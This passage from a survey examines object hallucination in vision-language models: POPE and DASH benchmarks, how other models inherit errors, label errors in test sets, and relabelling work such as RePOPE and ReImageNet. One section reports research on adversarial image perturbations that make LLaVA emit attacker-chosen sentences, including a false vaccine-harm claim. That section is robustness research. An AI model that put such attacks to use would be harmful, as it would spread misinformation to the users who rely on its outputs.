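Small open models now do much better. *SAVAA* (2026) reports 93.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B in the random version and 88.5% in the popular one, averaged over questions about MSCOCO and two other image collections. InternVL3.5-8B scored 91.0% and 82.9%. These figures and the models' recall imply that in the popular version, Qwen3-VL-8B reported about 14% of the absent objects as present, and InternVL3.5-8B about 27%.

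A model can also score high accuracy while missing many objects that are present. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.4% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the adversarial version of POPE, with a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 77.8%. The model missed about 22% of the objects marked as present but reported only about 5% of the absent ones. More than four-fifths of its errors were missed objects, so its POPE accuracy is a poor measure of how often it hallucinates.

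POPE also covers only 80 common object classes. A model might answer its questions well and still hallucinate less common objects, or hallucinate objects in kinds of scenes that MSCOCO lacks.

### DASH: searching for hallucinations in billions of photographs

*DASH* (2025), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, describes an automatic search for such failures among web photographs. The search is a form of adversarial filtering, but it does not wait for failures to turn up in a random pool. For one VLM and one object, it works as follows:

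1. **Write text queries.** A language model describes scenes that might make a VLM report the object although it is absent. For a surfboard, it might describe an empty beach with high waves.
2. **Optimise images.** Starting from these descriptions, a diffusion model generates pictures. The search then adjusts the diffusion model's inputs until the VLM says that the object is there while an object detector, a separate model that locates named objects, finds nothing.
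3. **Retrieve real photographs.** The search looks in LAION-5B, a collection of several billion web images, for photographs that resemble the optimised pictures. It keeps those for which the VLM says "yes" and the detector still finds no object. A second search around these photographs looks for more of the same kind.
4. **Cluster the results.** Similar photographs go into one group, so that each group shows a kind of scene in which the VLM repeatedly makes the same mistake.

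A simpler variant skips the second step and searches for photographs directly with the text queries. It can find only misleading scenes described in the language model's queries, whereas the optimisation uses the VLM's answers to find others.

The optimisation minimises the sum of two losses. For a generated picture *x*, they are:

L_VLM = −log p("yes" | x, question)

L_det = −log(1 − p_det(object | x))

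The first loss falls as the VLM becomes more confident that the object is present, and the second falls as the detector becomes more confident that it is absent. Suppose the VLM initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and the detector gives the object a probability of 0.30. The losses are 1.61 and 0.36, for a total of 1.97. If the optimisation drew the object, the probabilities might rise to 0.99 and 0.95, and the detector's loss would raise the total to 3.01. An image that misleads the VLM but not the detector, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, has a total loss of only 0.07.

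A diffusion model mostly produces pictures that could be photographs, so an image search can find real photographs with the same misleading content. The generated pictures are used only as search queries, and the final collection contains only unaltered images. PGD could also make the VLM answer "yes" by changing the pixels directly, but an image search could not find real examples of the same effect, because PGD adds faint noise to an ordinary photograph and no other photograph contains that noise.

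Augustin and colleagues ran the search on PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, for 380 objects. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images in total, compared with 500 photographs in POPE. Each cluster has roughly 50 similar images on average, which a tester can examine for a shared cause.

The detector supplies the "no" labels, and it makes mistakes too. When people inspected a sample of the images, they found the object in 5.2% and judged another 7.8% ambiguous. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the VLM was right about some 50,000 images, and another 74,000 have no clear answer. Most of the collection would still be real hallucinations, but a tester should not count every image as a model error, especially in a cluster where the object is small or easily confused with something else.

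### Do other models make the same mistakes?

To make comparison easier, Augustin and colleagues assembled a smaller test set, DASH-B. The released version has 2,682 images for 70 objects, half without the object and half with it. (The paper's total of 2,642 appears to be an error.) The images without the object came from the search, so a different model's errors on them show how well the hallucinations transfer. The table gives part of the project's leaderboard.

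| Model | "No" when absent | "Yes" when present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 95.7% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 57.3% | 97.8% | 77.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 54.8% | 97.6% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 60.2% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 50.3% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 47.2% | 96.2% | 71.7% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 48.0% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 40.9% | 96.8% | 68.9% |
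| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama | 37.0% | 93.4% | 65.2% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 26.4% | 97.7% | 62.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 30.1% | 93.4% | 61.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna | 10.4% | 96.9% | 53.7% |

Many of the mistakes transfer to other models. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024, did best of the models listed but still reported the absent object in 23% of the images. Most of the others did so in 40% or more.

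The language model seems to matter a lot. The three versions of LLaVA-NeXT use the same vision encoder but different language models, and their share of correct "no" answers ranges from 10.4% to 37.0%. PaliGemma 2, which combines PaliGemma's vision encoder with a new language model, also rejected absent objects more often than PaliGemma did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the language model, because the images were found using PaliGemma and two of the LLaVA-NeXT versions, which puts those models at a disadvantage, like the ResNet-50 used to filter ImageNet-A.

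The effect of the vision encoder is harder to isolate. InternVL2.5-26B has a much larger encoder than the 8B version and scored ten points higher on absent objects, but its language model is also larger. The 26B, 38B and 78B versions use the same large encoder, and the proportion of correct "no" answers fell as their total size increased, so a larger language model evidently does not prevent these errors.

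Models differ in how often they answer "yes" in general, which complicates all such comparisons. LLaVA-OneVision, with half a billion parameters, rejected more absent objects than any InternVL model on the list, but it also rejected more of the objects that were present. Its apparent resistance to hallucination comes partly from answering "yes" less often. Similarly, PaliGemma2-10B rejected seven points more of the absent objects than the 3B version and confirmed five points fewer of the present ones.

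One way to allow for this is to compute the sensitivity index d′ from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of "yes" when present) − z(share of "yes" when absent)

The function *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that answers at random has a d′ of zero, whether it says "yes" to 10% or 90% of the questions. LLaVA-OneVision has a d′ of about 1.5 and InternVL2.5-78B about 2.0, so InternVL2.5-78B separates the two groups of images better, although its accuracy is one percentage point lower. The calculation assumes that a model's internal evidence for an object follows two normal curves of equal width, one for images with the object and one for images without it. Nobody has checked that assumption here, so the exact values deserve little weight. LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna has the lowest d′ in the table, about 0.6, so a tendency to answer "yes" does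 not fully explain its poor result.

### Newer models and longer questions

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, tested several models on both POPE and DASH-B.

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.6% | 68.3% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 74.6% |

The model with the best POPE score did worst on DASH-B, scoring not much above the 50% expected from guessing. The four models' scores span about three points on POPE and 23 on DASH-B. A model can therefore do well on common objects in MSCOCO scenes and still do poorly on other images. InternVL's newer generation did not improve on the older one, whose 8B version scored 71.7% on DASH-B. These are all fairly small open models, so their scores don't show how the largest commercial models would do.

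Xiao and colleagues also found that hallucinations become more frequent as questions get longer. They started with a question about one absent object, then asked increasingly detailed questions. Each contained exactly one false element, which could be an object, an attribute such as a colour, or a relation between objects, so the right answer was always "no". On one set of images, the accuracy of InternVL3.5-14B fell from about 80% for the simplest questions to about 20% for the most detailed. On a second set, it fell from about 58% to about 15%.

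This drop could come from the model's general tendency to agree, since "yes" is the only wrong answer. The main FINER test therefore uses paired multiple-choice questions. For a picture of a cat and a door frame, one question asks whether the model can see a cat and a door frame, and the other asks about a cat and a pillar. The correct answer to the second is "No, but I can see cat and door frame", and the wrong options name other objects. Each question has five options, and the model scores a point only if it gets both questions right, so guessing succeeds 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5).

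Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest commercial model in the study, got 75.7% of the object pairs right on the first set of images and 64.4% on the second. It did worst on questions with a false premise, such as asking what is next to a rock but giving the wrong colour for the rock. It scored 58.2% on these questions for the first set and 49.6% for the second.

Some of these errors may be faults in the test. Language models wrote the false elements, another VLM checked that they were really absent, and people inspected only samples, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A person answering quickly might also accept a long question in which only one detail is false.

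### Training a model on its own hallucinations

If a cluster shows a real weakness, training on its images should reduce the errors. *DASH* reports a test of this in which PaliGemma-3B was fine-tuned on images that the search had found for it. Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, with a small loss on POPE. However, the project's leaderboard lists the original PaliGemma at 62.0%, and from that baseline the gain would be only about half as large.

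The small loss on POPE matters because a model could improve on the absent objects just by learning to answer "no". Xiao and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained InternVL3.5-8B to imitate correct answers, using only questions about objects that were not in the picture. Its accuracy on a relabelled version of POPE fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. When the training also included questions whose answer was "yes", accuracy rose slightly, from 91.5% to 92.2%.

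Their preferred method uses both kinds of question to train the model to rank a correct answer above a wrong one. Without using any DASH images, it raised InternVL3.5-8B from 68.3% to 74.5% on DASH-B and the 14B version from 55.8% to 61.3%, though both remained far from reliable. These gains are somewhat better evidence than PaliGemma's that a model has learned to base its answers more closely on the image, since the training and test images came from different sources.

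### Hallucinations caused by perturbations

An attacker can also deliberately cause hallucinations. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two VLMs that use the same CLIP vision encoder. Perturbations of at most 2/255 lowered the score of LLaVA's captions for MSCOCO images from 115.5 to 4.0 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to captions written by people. They also lowered its accuracy on one set of questions about pictures from 74.5% to 2.9%, and perturbations of at most 4/255 lowered it to zero.

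In a targeted version, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce a particular sentence, such as a claim that someone had suffered severe side effects after a vaccination. With 10,000 steps per image, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255. This goes beyond ordinary object hallucination, because the attacker chooses the entire text, which need not relate to the picture. A low caption score doesn't by itself show that a model hallucinated objects either, since a caption can also score badly by leaving things out.

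Schlarmann and colleagues then replaced CLIP with versions that had undergone adversarial training. Their own method compares the embedding φ(z) of a perturbed image with the original encoder's embedding φ₀(x) of the clean one, and minimises

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x

PGD finds the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest, and training reduces that distance. The language model can use the new embeddings without further training because they stay close to the old ones. None of the 150 targeted attacks at 4/255 worked against an encoder trained at that bound.

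The defence made LLaVA worse at telling which objects were in unperturbed images. Its average F1 on POPE fell from 84.5% with the original CLIP encoder to 80.8% with the new encoder trained at 2/255 and 76.3% with the one trained at 4/255. With encoders trained by an earlier method that relies on ImageNet labels, it fell further, to 75.9% and 72.2%. This fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that faint patterns carry useful information about the classes, since a robust encoder has to use fewer of them.

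Yu and colleagues combined the two problems by running POPE on perturbed images, including some perturbed to add an object that wasn't there. Their system, ORCA, checks a VLM's answer by putting further questions to several small vision models and looking for contradictions. If the VLM reports a person in a brown shirt, ORCA might ask the other models what is wearing a brown shirt.

ORCA was on average 20.11 points more accurate than the VLMs alone on perturbed images, and about 22 points more accurate on clean ones. Because the gain was similar without an attack, most of it probably comes from replacing weak answers with better ones rather than from protection against attacks. On clean images, mPLUG-Owl, one of the three VLMs, got only 54% of the random questions right alone and 94.7% with ORCA. Cross-checking seems to help about as much under attack, even though the perturbations were of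 a kind that tends to transfer between models.

### Hallucinations that begin in the vision encoder

Researchers have mostly blamed object hallucinations on the language model, which learns that forks go with plates and mentions a fork whether or not it is visible. POPE's adversarial questions rest on this idea. Xu and colleagues argue that many errors start earlier, when the vision encoder misrepresents the picture, particularly if the answer is only a word or two long and gives the language model little text of its own to build on. (They count a missed object as a hallucination too, which is broader than the usual meaning.)

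Their first evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5. The similarity between the image and text embeddings averaged 0.158 when the model answered correctly and −0.122 when it did not. They also measured the spread of the areas that Grad-CAM highlighted for each answer. When the model missed an object that was present, these areas were 5.1% more spread out than in correct answers. When it reported an absent object, they were 6.2% more concentrated, as if the model had mistaken something in the picture for the object.

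These are correlations, and the differences in the highlights are small. The group therefore also changed the visual information directly and measured LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE. Adding noise, lowering the resolution or using a weaker encoder reduced it from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, and a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. This shows, as expected, that the quality of the visual information affects the errors, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of the original mistakes began in the encoder. The differences among the LLaVA-NeXT versions on DASH-B suggest that the language model is also an important cause.

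Xu and colleagues also used PGD to search for perturbations that reversed the model's answer about an object. Small ones were enough, so they concluded that many pictures are close to making the model hallucinate. But such attacks fool nearly every undefended vision model, on pictures it classifies easily as well as on hard ones. The attack also follows the gradient through the whole VLM, so its success does not show which part caused the error. The transfer results from Schlarmann and colleagues are more specific about the source of the error. Images perturbed to fool OpenFlamingo also lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, although the two models share only their vision encoder. With a robust encoder, LLaVA scored above 90 on the same images.

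Xu and colleagues then trained models on pairs of images that differed only in the perturbation. The text embedding had to be closer to the image the model described correctly than to its perturbed copy. The table shows the effect on the adversarial version of POPE. The shares of absent objects are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects reported |
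|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 77.9% | 91.1% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 84.1% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 86.4% | 77.8% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 87.7% | 85.2% | 10% |

LLaVA reported far fewer absent objects than before and confirmed almost as many present ones, which is the result a fix for hallucination should produce. Qwen2.5-VL also became more accurate, but only because it missed fewer present objects. It reported absent objects about twice as often.

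## Why failures picked out by a model are often labelling errors

A yes-or-no test records an object hallucination when the model answers "yes" and the label is "no". If the annotators overlooked the object, the test counts a correct "yes" as a hallucination. Such errors can be rare in the whole test set but common among the recorded failures, because a good model seldom fails on correctly labelled images.

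### Counting the failures of a good model

Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of 10,000 images are wrong. This rate is realistic, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten popular datasets. Suppose also that a model gets 95% of the correctly labelled images right, and that its answers conflict with 90% of the wrong labels. The table compares this model with a better one that gets 99% of the correctly labelled images right.

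| | Images | Failures, 95% model | Failures, 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 9,700 | 485 | 97 |
| Wrong label | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 755 | 367 |
| Share of failures with a wrong label | | 36% | 74% |

Bayes' rule gives the share for any other values:

P(wrong label | failure) = πc / (πc + (1 − π)m)

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the test set, *c* is the share of those labels that differ from the model's prediction, and *m* is the model's error rate on correctly labelled images. For the first model, labelling errors make up 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.0485), or 36%, of the apparent failures.

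The better model makes 388 fewer genuine errors, but the 270 label errors remain, so they make up a larger share of its recorded failures. If a model made no mistakes, every recorded failure would be a label error. Someone who studies the better model's failures without checking the labels will therefore learn less about the model and more about the annotators.

Real models often contradict fewer than 90% of the wrong labels, because their training data contain similar mistakes. Guo's figures imply that an ordinary ResNet-50 contradicted about 59% of ImageNet's wrong validation labels. Even so, 28% of the images it was recorded as getting wrong were mislabelled. Across 66 classifiers, this share rose with accuracy, from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate one.

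### What stricter filters keep

Adversarial filtering often requires several models to fail, which makes the problem worse. All 66 classifiers failed on 3.8% of the validation images. Most of these images were mislabelled, and a mislabelled image was about 13 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be in this group. Of the group, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object where no classifier named anything in the picture, which is what a builder of a hard test set would want.

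When models are very accurate, many of the failures they pick out can be labelling errors even if the dataset has few such errors. On CIFAR-10, about 50 people classified each test image, and their most common answer differed from the reference label for only 0.8% of the images. Guo's strictest filters, built from classifiers that were up to 99% accurate, left between 13 and 36 images, about half of which were mislabelled.

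Questions with free-form answers show a similar pattern. VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs, has ten human answers per question and treats the most common one as official. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of the questions that six VLMs all failed. One question asked what kind of traveller would appreciate an advertisement on a bus. The official answer was "london traveler", which three people had given, while others wrote "tourist", "british" or "adventurer". A VLM that answers "tourist" fails this question if the test accepts only the official answer.

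Human checks after filtering can undo the effect. AdVQA, another set of questions about images, contains questions that fooled a model, but at least two other people then judged whether each question could be answered from the picture. Only 10.5% of its questions have disputed answers, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo had expected the opposite and suggested the human check as an explanation afterwards. Judging by one annotator's labels, the hand-selected ImageNet-A similarly has no more label errors than ImageNet.

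The same arithmetic helps people looking for label errors. Northcutt and colleagues used models to flag suspicious labels and had people check only those. Builders of hard test sets do almost the same thing when they collect a model's failures, but they keep the flagged images as test items.

### Half of PaliGemma's false positives

POPE's questions about absent objects provide a clear example. PaliGemma-3B answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions labelled "no", which looks like a hallucination rate of 3.0%. For *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein looked at all 137 photographs again:

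| What the photograph showed | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Object absent | 71 | 51.8% |
| Object present | 35 | 25.5% |
| Ambiguous | 31 | 22.6% |

Only about half of PaliGemma's recorded hallucinations were clearly hallucinations. In a full relabelling, 1.7% of POPE's "no" labels were wrong and another 4.3% were ambiguous. Wrong labels were about 15 times as common among PaliGemma's failures as among all the "no" questions.

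Label errors accounted for 35 of PaliGemma's failures, a quarter of the total, even though it answered "yes" to fewer than half of the roughly 77 questions wrongly labelled "no". Their share was this high because PaliGemma answered "yes" to only about 1.7% of the questions about objects that were clearly absent.

Selecting a model's most confident failures can raise the share of labelling errors further. In *SpecLook*, a study of faster ways for VLMs to zoom in on images, Ding and Zhang (2026) checked 234 confident answers that POPE counted as wrong. Under corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were ambiguous, and 56, or about a quarter, were real mistakes.

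Augustin and colleagues' own search found many more genuine failures than POPE's questions had, so label errors made up a much smaller share of the images it returned.

### Relabelling all of POPE

*RePOPE* (2025), by Neuhaus and Hein, relabels POPE in full. Two people reviewed POPE's 500 photographs and agreed on one of three answers for each question: "yes" if the object was visible, "no" if it was not, and "ambiguous" if they could not decide. POPE's three versions share the same 1,500 "yes" questions.

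| Original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The "yes" labels were much less accurate than the "no" labels, although a "yes" should be easier to check. In most of the wrong "yes" labels, the original annotators had mistaken one object for a similar or related one: a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, a mouse and keyboard for a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella.

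Wrong "no" labels usually involved objects that were easy to miss, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. These errors were least common in the random version, because a randomly chosen object seldom fits the scene. The popular and adversarial versions use objects that are more likely to appear, so the objects are more often present despite the "no" label.

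The ambiguous cases mostly depended on definitions. The original annotators had been inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car. Neuhaus and Hein dropped these questions and changed the labels that were clearly wrong.

RePOPE used only two annotators, and a stricter reading of words such as "car" would change some of their decisions. But an independent audit found a similar error rate. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one POPE question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label, and RePOPE's figures also come to about 10% if the shared "yes" questions are counted only once.

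POPE-R, an earlier correction, found similar faults. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. They removed questions that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on the random version rose from 85.8% to 91.2%. Its recall rose from 78.2% to 89.5%, while its precision fell from 92.1% to 89.6%. The scores of models tested on RePOPE changed in the same way, as expected if many of the original "yes" labels were wrong.

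### How wrong "yes" labels changed the ranking

Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open VLMs on both sets of labels. The table shows some of them, ranked by F1 averaged over the three versions.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
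| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9% (13) | 92.8% (5) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

The models that fell had answered "yes" more often than the ones that rose. A wrong "yes" label rewards a model that answers "yes" readily and penalises one that correctly distinguishes the scooter from a motorcycle.

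InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B moved from third to first. Of the 1,500 questions originally labelled "yes", InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 1,402 and Ovis2-4B to 1,294, a lead of 108. On the random version with corrected labels, the lead was 37. About two-thirds of InternVL's apparent advantage therefore came from questions where the object was absent or its presence unclear. Ovis2-4B appeared to miss 206 objects in the original test and an average of 56 after the correction.

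The change in rank makes the effect look larger than it is. The top ten models on POPE were only 1.3 points apart, so small changes could reorder them. F1 also favours models that answer "yes" often. By plain accuracy, Ovis2-4B was already ahead on the original labels, 90.3% to 89.5%, though F1 did not show this. The correction widened its lead to about 2.4 points, if present and absent objects count equally.

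The number of false positives in the random version changed even more. It rose from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B, from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B and from 11 to 34 for PaliGemma-3B, although the models' answers had not changed. The counts rose because roughly 140 labels changed from "yes" to "no". A model's "yes" to one of these questions counted as correct under the old labels but as a hallucination under the new ones. InternVL2.5-26B must have answered "yes" to at least 51 of these questions.

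In the adversarial version, false positives fell slightly for most models. The correction moved the same 140 or so questions to "no", but it also dropped or reversed about 140 of the original "no" labels, and those 140 had accounted for many of the recorded hallucinations.

Label errors do not always affect rankings this much. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors did not change the models' ranking on the benchmarks. POPE's errors had a larger effect because they were mostly in the same direction and the models differed in how readily they output "yes".

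### Correcting a score when the wrong labels are unknown

A tester may know roughly how many labels are wrong without knowing which ones. In a yes-or-no test with random label errors, this is enough to correct a score. Let *e* be the model's true error rate and η the share of wrong labels. The test records a failure when exactly one of the two, the model or the label, is wrong:

observed = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

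When both are wrong, they agree, and the test records a success. Solving for *e* gives

e = (observed − η) / (1 − 2η)

Suppose a model has an observed error rate of 8% and 5% of the labels are wrong. Its true error rate is then 0.03 / 0.90, or 3.3%. In 10,000 questions, it makes about 333 mistakes, and the test catches 317 of them. The test also counts 483 correct answers as mistakes, for a total of 800. (With more than two possible answers, the formula has to change, because a wrong answer and a wrong label can also differ from each other.)

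The formula works only if labels are no more or less likely to be wrong on the questions the model gets wrong. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a more general relation that includes the covariance between a model's accuracy and the rate of label errors. For a yes-or-no test, it becomes

observed = η + e(1 − 2η) − 2 · cov

where *cov* is positive if the model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same questions. In that case they often agree on a wrong answer, the observed error rate is too low, and the simple formula makes the model look better than it is.

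The formula gives an impossible result for POPE's "yes" questions. InternVL2.5-26B answered "no" to 98 of the 1,500, an observed error rate of 6.5%, while 9.3% of the labels were wrong. Even if we ignore the ambiguous questions, the formula gives a true error rate of −3.4%. The model had often made the same mistakes as the annotators, perhaps because scooters are easy to mistake for motorcycles.

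Filtering causes a different problem. Suppose a test builder keeps only the 755 failures from the first example, treats them as yes-or-no questions and assumes that 3% of the labels are still wrong. A perfect model would disagree with the 270 wrong labels, so its observed error rate would be 36%. The formula would correct this to 35%, although the model's true error rate is zero.

Using the filtered set's own rate of wrong labels, 36%, would fix the result for the perfect model but not for the model used as the filter. That model fails on all 755 questions by construction, and the formula gives it an error rate of more than 200%. Its errors and the label errors are not independent, since it got every correctly labelled question in the set wrong. A tester therefore has to relabel a sample from the filtered set instead of relying on a formula.

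### Why successes need checking too

Testers usually review only the failures, as Augustin and colleagues did with PaliGemma's 137 false positives. Such a review can remove unfair penalties, but it misses wrong answers that match a wrong label. PaliGemma apparently answered "no" to around 40 questions where the object was present but POPE's label was also "no", so the test counted those answers as correct.

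A model can often be marked correct for matching a wrong label. The figures for the ordinary ResNet-50 imply that this happened in about 6% of its recorded successes on ImageNet. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a collection of scanned documents that models sort into types such as letters and invoices. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet one reported accuracy is 98.8%. That model disagreed with only 1.2% of the test labels, so if 10.5% of those labels are wrong, it must have reproduced at least 88% of the wrong ones. Near-duplicates may have helped it do so, since about 35% of the test pages have one in the training set.

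Guo measured the effect of correcting labels in both directions, using ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Half of the images come from ImageNet, so the new labels from Volkov and colleagues apply to them. For 32% of the images in that half, none of the test's accepted answers is correct.

When Guo added the newly found classes to the accepted answers and kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Adding accepted answers can only raise a score. Guo then accepted only the classes that people had found in the image, and left out images with no ImageNet class. On the remaining images, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. About 26% of the model's recorded errors became successes, but 13% of its recorded successes became errors, which cancelled most of the gain.

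### Keeping hard images while removing bad labels

One objection to this kind of cleaning is that it makes the test easier. People disagree most about small, hidden or unusual objects, which are also hard for models. If reviewers drop every disputed image, they may remove the failures the test was meant to find, and scores will rise without any improvement in the models.

Dropping ambiguous questions does remove some that were difficult for the model. PaliGemma answered "yes" to roughly 16% of the ambiguous "no" questions, but to only 1.7% of those about clearly absent objects. But a question can be hard without being ambiguous. Whether a teddy bear counts as a bear is ambiguous because looking at the image for longer doesn't settle it. The strip of carrot in the coleslaw is easy to overlook, but the answer is clearly "yes" once someone points it out, and RePOPE kept that question with a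 corrected label.

Reviewers can separate the two cases by relabelling failures and successes together, without knowing which are which or seeing the model's answers. A reviewer who knows that a strong model's answer was "yes" may look harder for the object, or accept something that only resembles it. Blind reviewers have to apply the same standard to every image. If they drop ambiguous images, they do so from both groups, so the model's score cannot rise just because people examined its failures more sceptically.

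A tester who cannot relabel everything can take random samples of the failures and the successes, but has to weight the results by the size of each group. The first example had 755 failures and 9,245 successes, so an unweighted sample with equal numbers of each would greatly exaggerate the share of wrong labels in the whole test set.

Guo's results show that many of the classifiers' failures were unfair, but that the images left after careful checking were still much harder than normal ones. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed on each of 5,735 ImageNet validation images. Guo kept the 444 that, according to two separate relabelling projects, showed only the labelled class. Another 36 classifiers, which had played no part in the selection, averaged 44% accuracy on these images, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the whole validation set.

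That check was stricter than necessary. About 58% of the 5,735 images had a correct label, but only 8% passed, mainly because the rule excluded pictures with several objects and required both projects to agree. A tester interested in cluttered scenes would have lost most of the useful images. Accepting every correct class in a picture would keep more of them.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and a tester can measure these by mixing in images whose correct labels are already known. Guo had one volunteer judge labels from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard without seeing any model's answers, and included 30 such control images. The volunteer never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones that they reached a decision on. A correction similar to the one for yes-or-no tests can take this into account:

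true share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here *a* is the rate at which the reviewer rejects correct labels and *b* is the rate at which they accept wrong ones. In the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet, the volunteer rejected 41% of the labels they could decide on. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.29, the corrected share of wrong labels is about 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because the estimate of *b* relies on only 14 wrong control labels.

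## Labelling a test set reliably

A correction formula can adjust a model's total score, but anyone studying individual failures has to know which labels are right. Asking more people to label each picture is of limited help, because people who misunderstand a class in the same way can agree on the wrong label. A reliable procedure therefore addresses problems with the classes before anyone labels a picture.

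### How ImageNet got its labels, and who checked them

ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each class and asked people whether the class was present in each picture. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) showed how this question can mislead. The label "quill" seems to fit one photograph until "feather boa" is offered as an alternative, and another photograph labeled "passenger car" shows a school bus. The procedure also gave each picture only one label, even when it showed more than one object, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

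Beyer and colleagues therefore let people compare several candidate labels. Six models proposed about seven per image, and five people judged each one, answering "yes" or "no" if they were at least 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. To save work, the researchers kept the original label without review when all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images to check.

Other audits followed. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for 150 out of 10,000 images, no annotator thought the labelled object was present. This criterion is very strict, so 1.5% is a low estimate of the error rate. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues had people check labels that an algorithm had flagged, and found errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels. In 2022 Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes of one strong classifier.

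Beyer, Northcutt and Vasudevan all used models to choose which images people would review, so reviewers probably never saw wrong labels that the models had learned to reproduce. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study.

### Defining the classes from the pictures

ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues released in August 2026, covers the whole validation set. Seven annotators aged 16 to 50 labelled the images after the research team trained them. None was an expert in fine-grained subjects such as snake species. One lead annotator stayed throughout and needed a basic understanding of machine learning, because renaming a class can change models' scores.

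Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team sorted them into 97 groups of related classes. The median group had seven classes, and the largest had 59, all of them birds. Annotators working through one group could see the classes they were likely to confuse side by side, which they could not do with the original yes-or-no question.

Before labelling, annotators looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table. Class names were a poor guide to the pictures. "Ear, spike" nominally refers to grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn. "Tiger cat" contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Volkov and colleagues cite their earlier analysis, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), for this problem. Where possible, the team changed the name or definition to fit the pictures instead of discarding them.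 This keeps the test set large, but the new definitions describe the validation pictures and may not fit the training pictures that classifiers learned from.

Annotators also learned rules for classes that overlap:

- If one class is a kind of another, as a bathtub is a kind of tub, choose the more specific one.
- If one object is part of another, as a space bar is part of a keyboard, label both.
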